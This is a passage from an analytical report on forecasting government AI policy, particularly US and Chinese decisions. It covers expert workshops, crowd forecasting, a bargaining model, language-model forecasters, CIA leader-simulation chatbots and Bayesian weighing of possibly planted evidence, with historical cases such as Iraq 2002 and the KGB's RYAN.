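1. Investigate: after some training in forecasting, participants entered their own probabilities and reasons without seeing anyone else's.
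2. Discuss: the organisers revealed all the forecasts under pseudonyms and presented historical data, and a facilitator led a discussion of the disagreements.
3. Estimate: participants gave their final probabilities, each with a 90% range.
4. Aggregate: the organisers averaged the answers.

Writing down an estimate before the discussion makes it harder for one confident speaker to pull the whole group along.

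The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five reference classes, which are sets of past cases that share a relevant feature with the case in question. The government led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious scientific and engineering technologies, 57% of the technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies and 23% of past AI developments. An analyst could therefore defend almost any base rate between a quarter and three-quarters. The organisers' tool gave 59% when it weighted the classes equally.

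Participants ended up well below that, at an average of 34%, with an average range of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The group also divided its 34% among five kinds of project:

| Kind of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories under government coordination | 14% |
| Voluntary contract with one company | 9% |
| Government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
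| Nationalisation of a company's project midway | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% |

The workshop's 34% is higher than the probability of below 10% given to the earlier question, about Washington taking control of what a leading developer trains, largely because 23 of the 34 points come from consortiums and contracts, which companies might join willingly. The earlier question excluded contracts that a company signs freely. Nationalisation and legal compulsion add up to only 7%, so a Chinese analyst who read the 34% as the chance of a government takeover would greatly overestimate that chance.

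The most common argument for a government project was fear that China would catch up. On the other side, four participants thought Washington would prefer to support private companies, and four thought the technology might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise a project. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed strengthens the argument about timing, but faster progress also gives officials more reason to intervene.

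Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts because of the historical data. But the organisers concluded that the workshop had changed few minds, partly because the first forecasts closely predicted the final ones (R² = 0.9). The R² alone doesn't show this, because it would also be high if everyone had moved up by twenty points. However, the individual revisions were also small on average, and the ranges did not get narrower. The participants apparently disagreed because they had different views of how Washington works, which an afternoon's discussion did not change.

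Nobody can yet say whether 34% was a good forecast. The event may be a decade away, and if nobody runs the experiment that would measure a tenfold speed-up, a panel of experts will have to decide whether it has happened. When the 34% forecast was made, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 13% for a similar question with a different definition.

A panel on Beijing would also be harder to recruit. The workshop could draw on people who had worked inside the US government, but an American organiser will struggle to find former staff of the Cyberspace Administration of China, just as a Chinese organiser will struggle to find former Pentagon officials. The participants would mostly have read the same public sources, and averaging their forecasts would cancel out individual mistakes but not the ones they all share.

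The organisers also worried that overconfident forecasts of an American project could lead other countries to start their own projects.

### Crowds on US-China questions

A panel can be much larger if the questions are simple enough for people to answer online. CSET's Foretell project, which began as a pilot, tried this with technology and security policy. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes the three scenarios for AI and US-China relations that the project started from. The two countries stay in a tense balance, tensions subside as the global AI industry grows, or globalisation breaks down and AI becomes increasingly national. Crowds are good at forecasting specific, near-term events but struggle with questions this broad, so Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, linked the scenarios to trends that a crowd could forecast.

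RAND's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020) records the crowd's 2021 forecast for one of these trends, research collaboration. The crowd thought a share between 17% and 19% was most likely, and gave it a 44% chance. The true share was between 15% and 17%, a range the crowd had given a 21% chance. Dividing the probability equally among the five possible answers would have given that range 20%.

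This is a poor result, but events with a 21% chance should happen about a fifth of the time, so one question is weak evidence of the crowd's general accuracy. The participation figures are more worrying. The 106 forecasters made only 149 forecasts in just over five months, so at least 63 of them forecast only once. A crowd that updates so rarely will be slow to notice a policy change.

Foretell became part of a University of Maryland programme called INFER in January 2022, according to CSET, and RAND relaunched it under its own name in 2024. Several thousand people took part over the years. RAND has since closed the programme and turned the site into an archive, so analysts can no longer ask its forecasters new questions about Chinese AI.

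Before its crowd-forecasting project closed, RAND used the crowd to test an expert panel. Both groups forecast whether China would be able to make advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, by 2026 and by 2030. ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026) reports that the panel was slightly more accurate, although the two groups named similar factors. RAND published the comparison in May 2026, so it could have checked accuracy only for the earlier date, which is too little evidence for choosing panels over crowds. The forecasts also concerned a capability, which depends partly on physics, whereas an undisclosed policy can change because a few officials change their minds.

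### A bargaining model of an AI rule

Panels mostly estimate whether something will happen. Bueno de Mesquita's *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) describes a method for predicting what a decision will contain. It treats a policy as the result of bargaining among people who want different things and can put pressure on each other. The original version needs three numbers for each actor: its position, its potential influence, and its salience, meaning how much it cares about this issue compared with everything else it has to do. These numbers usually come from interviews with country specialists.

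Suppose China is deciding how strictly to control the training of large AI models. The options run from 0, where companies need not tell anyone, to 100, where they need a licence for every large training run. All the numbers here are invented.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet regulator | 80 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Industry ministry | 40 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
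| AI companies | 10 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 |

The simplest forecast is the average position, weighted by influence and salience:

(80 × 40 + 40 × 40 + 10 × 20) / (40 + 40 + 20) = 50

On this scale, 50 might mean that companies have to register large training runs but don't need permission.

Bueno de Mesquita's model goes further and asks who would challenge whom. Suppose the regulator demands that the ministry accept its position. The model uses the ministry's salience as the probability that it resists, here 50%. If it does resist, the outcome depends on the strength of the two sides. The companies' position is closer to the ministry's, so they would back the ministry, and in a simplified calculation the regulator would have 40 points of weight against 60. Its chance of getting its way is therefore:

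0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%

If the ministry made the challenge instead, the regulator would resist 80% of the time, and the ministry would win 60% of those fights. Its overall chance of winning would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. The ministry has more allies, but the regulator does slightly better because the ministry cares less about the issue.

Each actor compares the expected result of a challenge with what it would get by leaving the other actor alone. The model repeats this for every pair in both directions, so three actors require six calculations. The newer version then updates the positions and runs further rounds until another round would leave the actors worse off on average. It also adds a fourth input, resolve, which measures how strongly an actor prefers holding firm to reaching an agreement.

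An analyst can use the example to see which missing fact would matter most. Suppose the industry ministry has publicly taken a position of 40 but would privately accept 70. Using 70 raises the weighted average from 50 to 62 and the weighted median, the point with half the total weight on either side, from 40 to 70. The original model uses each actor's stated or inferred bargaining position, so it can be badly wrong about a government whose ministries hide their real positions.

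The method should therefore work best on a Chinese rule after the regulator has published a draft and companies and scholars have begun to argue about it in public. It is much less useful for a secret programme, because an outsider may not know which agencies are involved. A Chinese analyst studying Washington could find most actors' positions in hearings, lobbying records and leaks, but would have more trouble estimating how much influence each actor has on the president in a given week.

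### What the CIA's 90% means

The best-known evidence for the method comes from the CIA. Stanley Feder, who spent twenty years as an intelligence analyst there and at the National Intelligence Council, used and evaluated the original model. Bueno de Mesquita reports that evaluators found it accurate in about 90% of more than 1,700 cases. Feder told the Hoover Institution that the agency made the forecasts before the events happened, which rules out fitting the model to known results.

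*Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) lists a sample of the questions, including what policy Beijing would adopt towards Taiwan's role in the Asian Development Bank, who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed.

But the critic Kesten Green pointed out that the specialists who supplied the numbers were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out the more important result. According to Feder, the model was exactly right in about 60% of cases, and the specialists only half as often. If so, the model produced more precise forecasts from the specialists' knowledge than the specialists did themselves.

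Feder also told Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling* that whenever the model and the experts disagreed, the model turned out to be correct. Few of those disagreements can have been about the direction of a policy, because the model's success rate would then have been clearly higher than the experts', and both were about 90%. Most must have been about how far a policy would go. Predicting that correctly is still useful, but it is less impressive than regularly predicting a policy's direction when the experts get it wrong.

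In *Reading tarot on K Street*, the psychologist Tetlock objects more broadly that a success rate means little without a benchmark, since a forecaster in Phoenix can reach 90% by always predicting no rain. He adds that beating individual experts is easy, because averaging their opinions is often enough. Bueno de Mesquita answers that the CIA's questions were difficult and controversial. That addresses the Phoenix comparison but doesn't show that the model beat an average of expert opinions. He also concedes that most of the evaluations don't explain how they measured accuracy, and that what the model's 90% means "is not as clear as I would like".

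In a study of 162 European Union issues, the political scientist Christopher Achen found that the weighted average of the members' initial positions predicted decisions as well as or better than any of the complicated models, including Bueno de Mesquita's original one. When Bueno de Mesquita later tested a new model on nine EU issues, its median error was 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.5 for the weighted average and 18.5 for his original model.

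The new model's advantage depended on knowing each actor's resolve. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced the resolve estimates with the same neutral value for every actor, the model's average error rose from about 9 points to about 22, compared with about 12 for the weighted average. Resolve is probably the hardest of the four inputs to observe, because actors often bluff about it when bargaining. An outsider who has to guess a rival ministry's resolve could easily do worse with the new model than with the weighted average.

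Bueno de Mesquita thinks the European Union is an unfair test of his model, because its members deal with each other constantly and trade favours across issues, while the model describes bargaining by pressure and threats. Chinese ministries also deal with each other constantly, and an agency that gives way on AI this year may expect something in return next year. The model would therefore suit a sudden confrontation between Washington and Beijing over chips better than the drafting of an AI law.

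Timing is another weakness. Bueno de Mesquita gave the new model 1980 data on about 100 countries and had it predict how democratic each would be every year up to 2008. Assuming no change was more accurate than the model until about 1990, and less accurate after that. He attributes the errors before 1990 to the model predicting changes too soon. Even if he is right, a forecast that predicts the right change several years too soon could badly mislead a government preparing for next month's talks. He ran this test after the events, although the model had no data from after 1980.

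For AI policy, an analyst can start with the weighted average, which takes a few minutes and lets colleagues see which estimate they disagree about. The full model is worth the extra work only if it predicts similar past decisions more accurately than the average does.

### Language models against superforecasters

Language models can now do much of a panel's work by reading the news on a question and giving a probability. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published tests, the result that looks best for models comes from ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions on which people and models compete. In two rounds, a model was practically level with the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record. The model scored 0.108 and the superforecaster 0.111 on the Brier scale, where lower is better. Someone who assigned a 67% probability to everything that happened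 would score about 0.109.

The reviewers don't accept this as proof of equality, mainly because the answers were already known when the model was tested. A model may have learned an answer in training, or found it in an article that a search engine had given the wrong date. An earlier test used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, but newer models soon had training data from after those dates, according to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024). ForecastBench, which that paper introduced, therefore keeps adding questions about events that haven't happened yet.

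Small choices in the analysis can also decide whether a language model outscores human forecasters. On 177 Metaculus questions, a model scored 0.0999 against the human crowd's 0.0952, where lower is better. The model's score improved to 0.0934 after the researchers adjusted its probabilities to correct for systematic over- or underconfidence, but they didn't adjust the crowd's. Another researcher informally tried the method on different questions and could not reproduce the result.

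Models have improved so quickly in 2026 that a clear win over superforecasters in a live tournament would not be surprising. Such a win would show that models are very useful for questions such as whether China will publish a draft AI law, which have public answers and thousands of similar past cases. It would be weaker evidence that they can predict secret policy, because a tournament can only score questions whose answers become public.

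### Asking a virtual president

*CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (The Star, 2025) reports that CIA analysts can talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency has long had teams that combine secret intelligence with public information to profile leaders and predict their behaviour, and the chatbot now helps with that work. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised the tool as an example of quick and cheap development. The article gives no figures on how often a virtual leader's answers matched the real leader's actions.

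Anyone can make a rough simulation of a leader by giving a language model the leader's speeches and biography, describing a situation and telling the model to reply in character. The reply can closely match the leader's vocabulary, favourite arguments and grievances, but it may not reflect what the leader thinks.

A commercial model asked to simulate Xi Jinping was trained on his published speeches, news reports and foreign commentary. If Xi has secretly ordered a programme to build AGI and nothing about the order has leaked, the model's training text is the same as it would be without the order. Its answer is therefore equally likely whether or not the order exists, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. Asking a hundred times doesn't help, because all hundred answers come from the same text.

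The answer can even make an analyst's judgement worse. Suppose several American think tanks argue that Beijing is racing towards AGI, and their articles are in the chatbot's training data. The virtual Xi may then talk about winning the race. An analyst who has read the articles and treats this reply as further evidence counts the same opinions twice.

A leader's decisions can also differ from what he says. Even a perfect imitation of how Trump talked on the day of his "hoax" remark would probably have given little hint of the accord he signed two weeks later.

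If an intelligence agency adds secret reports to its model, its virtual leader may reflect real private information. But the evidence is in the reports, and an analyst who reads them directly can see who the source was and how reliable that source has been, which a fluent answer in the leader's voice tends to obscure.

Virtual leaders can still be useful for purposes that don't require their answers to be true. A negotiator can rehearse with one, much as officials rehearse with a colleague playing the other side. An analyst can ask one for the strongest objections a Chinese leader might raise to an inspection plan, then look for signs of those objections in real documents.

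### Testing the stand-ins

Public research offers little help in judging such tools. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 records of research on AI and related subjects, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Seven of these used strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The other five covered battlefield decision support, wargames, escalation, territorial disputes, and the balance between interests and ethics. One of those five compared language models with human experts in a wargame. This can show whether a model plays like an expert, but it doesn't test whether the model would make the same decisions as a particular leader, such as Xi or Trump.

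The true number of papers could be much higher. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 records that their screening would have excluded and found no relevant papers. If those records were a random sample, up to about 0.6% of excluded records could still be relevant, which would be more than 400 papers across the whole collection. Governments and their suppliers may also have classified tests. But the finding that no shared public test exists seems safe, since a test that everybody used would be easy to find.

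Pozniak and Sania explain why it is hard to build a foreign policy test. Governments keep some preferences private and misrepresent others, so the tester often doesn't know the right answer. A government also pursues security, money and political survival at the same time, which makes it unclear what a good decision would have been. They recommend testing limited tasks against the way officials already do them, instead of giving general scores for "foreign policy".

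One of their suggested tasks is mapping the actors in a dispute along with their interests and constraints, which is close to filling in the table for a bargaining model. A language model could read hundreds of Chinese documents and propose a numerical position for each ministry, with a source for each number. Specialists could check each number, which they can't do with a virtual leader's speech.

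A virtual leader needs a tougher test. An analyst could give a model only text from before a certain date, have it choose between options that the real leader faced afterwards, and repeat this for several dozen decisions that later became public. The model would need to have finished training before those decisions, because otherwise its training data might contain the answers. The analyst would then put the same questions to the same model without any role-play. If those forecasts are just as accurate, the role-play has imitated the leader's style without improving the predictions.

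## Combining signals into one probability when the rival may deceive

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to combine the evidence from official texts, chip counts and a panel's answers into one probability, but must choose a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The rival government may have arranged some of that evidence for the analyst to find, so the right ratio depends largely on how easily a government could produce the evidence if the hypothesis were false.

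### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis separated signals from indices. Signals, in this narrow sense, are statements or acts that a government means others to read, and a dishonest government can send many of them as easily as an honest one can. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* describes indices as either too hard to fake or integral to what the actor is.

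A public promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is a signal. An index of the same policy would be a launch system that can't work until two officers turn keys, and crews who train to turn them. Foreign analysts can rarely inspect such a system, so they mostly study the promise.

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* traces the American promise to keep a human in the loop to a sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. American officials then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China, which led to the joint statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024. In May 2026, as Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, but the joint statement covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". An AI system that warns a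 president of incoming missiles therefore falls under the American wording but arguably outside the joint one.

The newest version is the vaguest. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering only a "major military operation" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

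An index can be genuine and still mislead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research on how Chinese military researchers took the success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as a sign of American state power. Nobody could have faked AlphaGo's play, but it was an index of the skill of one company, a London laboratory that Google had bought.

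### What a promise costs

Some promises are harder to fake because making or breaking them leaves a leader worse off. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send such signals. They can tie their hands, for example with a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning, or sink costs, by paying at the start for something like mobilising troops.

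In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. A leader who would back down when challenged has little reason to send an expensive signal, so observers can believe leaders who send one. Leaders also do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admits that real leaders sometimes bluff, and leaves open why the model's logic fails in those cases. Slantchev, another political scientist, objects that military actions combine the two methods. Moving troops costs money immediately and also changes what a leader stands to lose by retreating.

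CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies this theory to AI and adds two mechanisms. The nuclear examples in the last column below are hypothetical.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's example for AI | A nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on breaking the promise | A public commitment to test models | A law against launching without a human act |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building test facilities | Building a second warning centre that people run by hand |
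| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Keeping account of the chips in data centres | Admitting foreign experts every year |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with some of it recoverable | Investing in models that people can interpret | Warning software that explains its alerts |

Reducible costs work because an honest government gets some value back for the extra money it spends, since officers who really make the decisions can use the software's explanations. A government that plans to leave the officers out wastes that money.

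CSET counts a government's own AI policy statements as tying hands. This overstates their force, because a statement constrains a government only if someone would notice a breach and punish it. In discussing promises not to use powerful AI to destroy a rival state, Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States appeared to gain. Voters would probably care more if a government let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but they might learn of that decision only after a launch.

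A state risks almost nothing by making some promises. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint "peace declaration" that nuclear war must never be fought, with a pledge of dialogue on nuclear risks but no timetable. Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). An American law is better evidence, because a later Congress can repeal it only in public. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, for example, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions.

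Time weakens costly signals too. Patell and Guest describe a "type shift" problem. Standard models treat a state's intentions as fixed, but leaders leave office and change their minds. A general who sincerely promised human control in 2024 might think differently in 2030 if a rival's AI had cut the time for a decision from ten minutes to two. Patell and Guest also describe a "power shift" problem, in which a cost that looks large today may later look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger.

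### How much the nuclear pledge should count

According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it relatively easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, though they have made no formal commitment to renounce one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of governments that intend to keep humans in charge would make such a pledge, and so would 80% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. An analyst who was 80% confident that a government intended to keep humans in charge would become 83% confident after it made the pledge.

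A refusal would matter much more. Its ratio is 0.05/0.20, or one quarter, which would lower the analyst's confidence from 80% to 50%. China's two-year delay before the 2024 statement therefore deserved some attention, though it was weaker evidence than a refusal because Beijing could have been holding out for something in return.

The pledge is also evidence about only some nuclear uses of AI. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that the worst nuclear risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from giving it authority to launch. A government could keep the pledge and still let software choose which warnings reach the president, so on that question the pledge has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however sincere it is. The pledge's wording is unsettled too, because SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches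 to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or "human-in-the-loop".

Changing how the forces operate would be more convincing. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) recommends that the nuclear powers move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A state that did this would give its leaders more time to think but accept a greater risk of losing missiles in a first strike. A state that wanted machines for their speed would be reluctant to make that trade.

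Leaders and their analysts may still weigh such evidence differently. Yarhi-Milo argues that perceptual biases and organisations' interests and routines affect which indicators people find credible, and so expects political leaders and intelligence agencies to disagree about an adversary's intentions. A president who has just shaken hands with Xi may give the handshake a ratio of 5 while the president's analysts give it 1. If both write down their ratios, they can at least see where they disagree.

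### Worked illustration: a hidden computing project

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a rival is running a hidden AI project with 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site. All numbers in this example are invented. The analyst starts at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) and then considers four pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained purchases of chips | 3 | 3:19 | 14% |
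| Researchers stop publishing | 2 | 6:19 | 24% |
| The government denies having a project | 1 | 6:19 | 24% |
| A satellite search finds nothing | 0.6 | 3.6:19 | 16% |

The denial doesn't change the probability because a government would issue it with or without a project. If the site exists, the search has a 40% chance of finding it and a 60% chance of missing it. If there is no site, the search will find nothing, assuming no false alarms. The ratio for a search that finds nothing is therefore 0.6/1. The 40% applies to a site that the rival has worked hard to conceal, since satellites reliably find a site of this size when nobody hides it.

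Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, given that the project exists and given that it doesn't. The purchases and the silence may have one innocent cause. Perhaps a company won a secret commercial contract, bought chips through an intermediary and told its researchers to stop publishing. Once the analyst knows about the purchases, the silence may then add nothing. The correct ratio for the second signal is:

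P(silence, given purchases and a project) / P(silence, given purchases and no project)

If both probabilities are the same, this ratio is 1 and the two signals together multiply the odds by only 3. The final odds are then 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to 19, a probability of about 9%.

A better search has an even larger effect. If the search would find an existing site 80% of the time, its ratio falls to 0.2. With independent signals, the odds become 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 to 19, or about 6%. If the signals also share a cause, the probability is about 3%.

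So the same observations support anything from 3% to 16%, depending on two judgements that photographs can't settle. An analyst who reports only "16%" hides this. Reporting the range and naming the two judgements would be more useful, because an official could then decide whether to pay for another satellite pass or for someone to find out who bought the chips.

The starting probability matters more than either, so two analysts who agree about every piece of evidence can still disagree about whether to be alarmed. Using the ratios in the table, an analyst who started at 1% would finish at about 4%, and one who started at 20% would finish at 47%.

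### Iraq in 2002

The National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons was a serious failure in combining evidence. US agencies produced it in October 2002, days before Congress voted to authorise force. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program". After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) recounts that the Senate Intelligence Committee found the judgements either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting.

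The case on biological weapons depended heavily on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who turned out to be lying. German intelligence questioned him, and US agencies circulated nearly a hundred reports of what he said. A presidential commission called the agencies' reliance on him the "primary reason" for their misjudgement, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. The commission also found that he influenced assessments in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge.

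A hundred reports from one man can't together count for more than the analyst's trust in him allows, because if he is a fabricator they are all false. An analyst who treats each report as almost worthless, with a likelihood ratio of just 1.05, but counts them as independent will multiply the odds by about 130. Nobody in Washington did this calculation explicitly, but analysts who see a file growing thicker can make the same mistake without using any numbers.

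Senate investigators reviewed some 45,000 pages and found no "unambiguous" intelligence showing that Iraq was still making illicit weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* reports that the agencies' analysts had attributed this shortage to Iraq's skill at denial and deception. They also tended to assume that Iraqis who denied the programmes were lying or ignorant, while taking seriously those who confirmed them. Interpreted this way, the evidence could only raise the estimated probability that the programmes existed.

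Under Bayes' rule, if finding a weapons site would raise the probability that Iraq was armed, failing to find one has to lower it, at least slightly. In the computing illustration, the probability was 24% before the satellite search. The search had a 0.24 × 0.4 = 9.6% chance of finding a site, which would have raised the probability to 100%, and a 90.4% chance of finding nothing, which lowered it to 15.9%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is still 24%. An analyst whose estimate would stay the same after an empty search must think the search had no chance of finding a site.

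Excellent concealment can therefore raise the likelihood ratio for an empty search to 1, but not above it. Believing that a rival hides things well is a reason to ignore the empty search, but not to become more confident that something is there. Obstructing inspectors is different, because the analyst can observe it and a guilty state may well be more likely to do it than an innocent one.

International inspectors had largely missed Iraq's extensive secret nuclear programme before 1991 (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*), so it was reasonable for the American analysts to start with a high probability that Iraq was hiding weapons. Saddam Hussein had also behaved as if he had weapons to hide. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he was armed. Few analysts seem to have given enough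 weight to the possibility that a weak state was obstructing inspectors to look strong.

A government that refuses to discuss its AI laboratories may be hiding a large project or how far behind it is.

### RYAN

Soviet intelligence made a different mistake in collecting evidence. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, started a worldwide effort to detect preparations for an American nuclear first strike. The KGB called the effort RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

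The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet with American power, using about 40,000 military, political and economic factors. A US presidential advisory board described it in a secret 1990 review, which the government declassified in 2015. The model fixed American power at 100. Soviet experts thought their country was safe from a first strike if it scored at least 60, and by 1984 it was scoring about 45. The precision of these scores was misleading because Moscow was treating an estimate of capability as an estimate of intention. A weighted sum of economic and military strength may show whether a country could win a war, but it is poor evidence that the country's leaders have decided to start one.

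Headquarters sent its officers abroad lists of things to watch. Those in London had to look for lights on late in government buildings and unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, later published some of these instructions. According to him, the London officers were more sceptical than Moscow about the danger, but they reported alarming information because Moscow had demanded it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which demanded more.

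Reporting only the alarming signs can turn reassuring evidence into a warning. Suppose officers watch 20 indicators, each of which has a 30% chance of looking suspicious if an attack is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. A suspicious indicator has a ratio of 1.5 and a calm one has a ratio of 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. In an ordinary week about four of the 20 look suspicious. Headquarters should combine all of them:

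1.5⁴ × 0.875¹⁶ ≈ 0.6

The week's full evidence makes an attack less likely. But if the officers report only the four suspicious indicators, headquarters multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.5⁴, or about five.

The remedy is for collectors to also report the indicators that show nothing unusual, and to tell headquarters how many they checked. An American agency that asks its officers for signs of a secret Chinese AGI programme will receive plenty, since Chinese laboratories hire people, buy chips and go quiet all the time. It would learn more by asking for the same facts about every large laboratory, including those that nobody suspects.

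In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leadership was. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war, and tended to treat their public alarm as propaganda. A 1990 review criticised that conclusion as much too confident. If the review was right, Soviet leaders mistook routine behaviour for preparation for war, and American analysts failed to recognise that their fear was real.

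### Planted signals

A rival can fabricate evidence as well as hide it. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies convinced German intelligence that the main attack would come at Calais. They used dummy landing craft, fake radio traffic and double agents, one of whom claimed to run 27 sub-agents who did not exist. German analysts seemed to have many independent sources, but British officers controlled nearly all of them.

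Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when a single rival could have arranged it. Governments can now produce false documents and pictures very cheaply, a risk Recorded Future raised about Chinese counterintelligence.

An analyst can include the possibility of planting in the likelihood ratio. In the computing illustration, suppose the unexplained purchases have a 60% chance of appearing if the project exists and a 20% chance if it doesn't, which gives the ratio of 3. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that a rival with no project would stage such purchases to look stronger. The chance of seeing purchases without a project becomes:

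0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4

The ratio falls to 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the final probability drops from 16% to about 9%. But an analyst who raises the chance of planting whenever a signal is unwelcome can explain away anything, so it helps to set that chance before seeing the evidence. It also helps to ask what the deception would cost, since staging a purchase of 100,000 advanced chips would cost billions of dollars, while leaking a forged memo costs almost nothing.

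### Closing the sources

The simplest countermeasure is to remove the evidence. In spring 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, cut many foreign universities off from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that studies by American think tanks using open Chinese data, including some by CSET, had helped prompt a wider clampdown on foreign access. In 2025 it reported that Chinese officials had stopped publishing hundreds of statistics, including some on land sales and foreign investment. The PLA purchase requests that Probasco and colleagues analysed in 2026 are also no longer online.

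Not all of this was aimed at people who study AI. Many of the missing statistics were economic figures that had become embarrassing, and officials may have taken down old tenders for ordinary reasons. The 2023 case is the clearest, because the published estimates apparently helped to close the sources they were based on. That is a drawback of publishing, but keeping the studies secret would have prevented other analysts from checking them.

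When foreign readers lose access to a database, an apparent halt in publishing becomes weaker evidence of a secret programme. In the illustration, the ratio is 2 when researchers stop publishing. After a closure, they may still be publishing where outsiders can't look, so the ratio moves back towards 1. An analyst who keeps using the old figure will overestimate the probability of secret programmes in the month after a closure. The material that remains open is also less representative, since officials have had a chance to remove what they don't want foreigners to read.

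A state can also change how it conceals its work. Allison and Herzog, who study nuclear weapons, describe three strategies, drawing on the political scientist Vipin Narang. A hedging state openly builds civilian technology that it could later turn into weapons. A hiding state works in secret. A sprinting state races for the weapon and no longer worries much about being seen. States switch between these strategies as detection improves or weakens, and a hiding state that fears exposure may start to sprint.

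The same could happen with AI. A government that learns satellites can find large hidden sites can divide its project among smaller ones. Or it can hedge by letting companies build enormous commercial data centres that it could requisition in a week. A search for hidden sites would then correctly find nothing, but the analyst would be wrong to infer that the government couldn't start a large project quickly.

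Allison and Herzog represent the contest as the ability to hide minus the ability to detect. They start it at 20 − 50 = −30 because they judge that nuclear detectors are currently ahead. The figures are illustrative, not measured. More usefully, they observe that detection has tended to improve in bursts, after a crisis exposes a gap, while commercial technology that helps with hiding improves continuously. If AI projects are similar, a detection rate of 40% will be out of date fairly soon, and probably too high.

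### Estimates that change the rival's policy

A rival may also change the policy itself. In Snyder's summary of Jervis's work on misperception, people tend to overestimate how much an opponent intends the harm it causes and underestimate how much it is reacting to them. An estimate that China is racing can lead Washington to build faster. Beijing may respond by starting the project the estimate described, and the American analysts will then appear to have been right from the start.

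Suppose the analyst in the illustration reports 16%, and Washington announces a crash programme in response. If there is a 10% chance that a rival with no project would now start one, the probability that the rival has a project rises to 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.10, or about 24%, even though the analyst's original evidence is unchanged.

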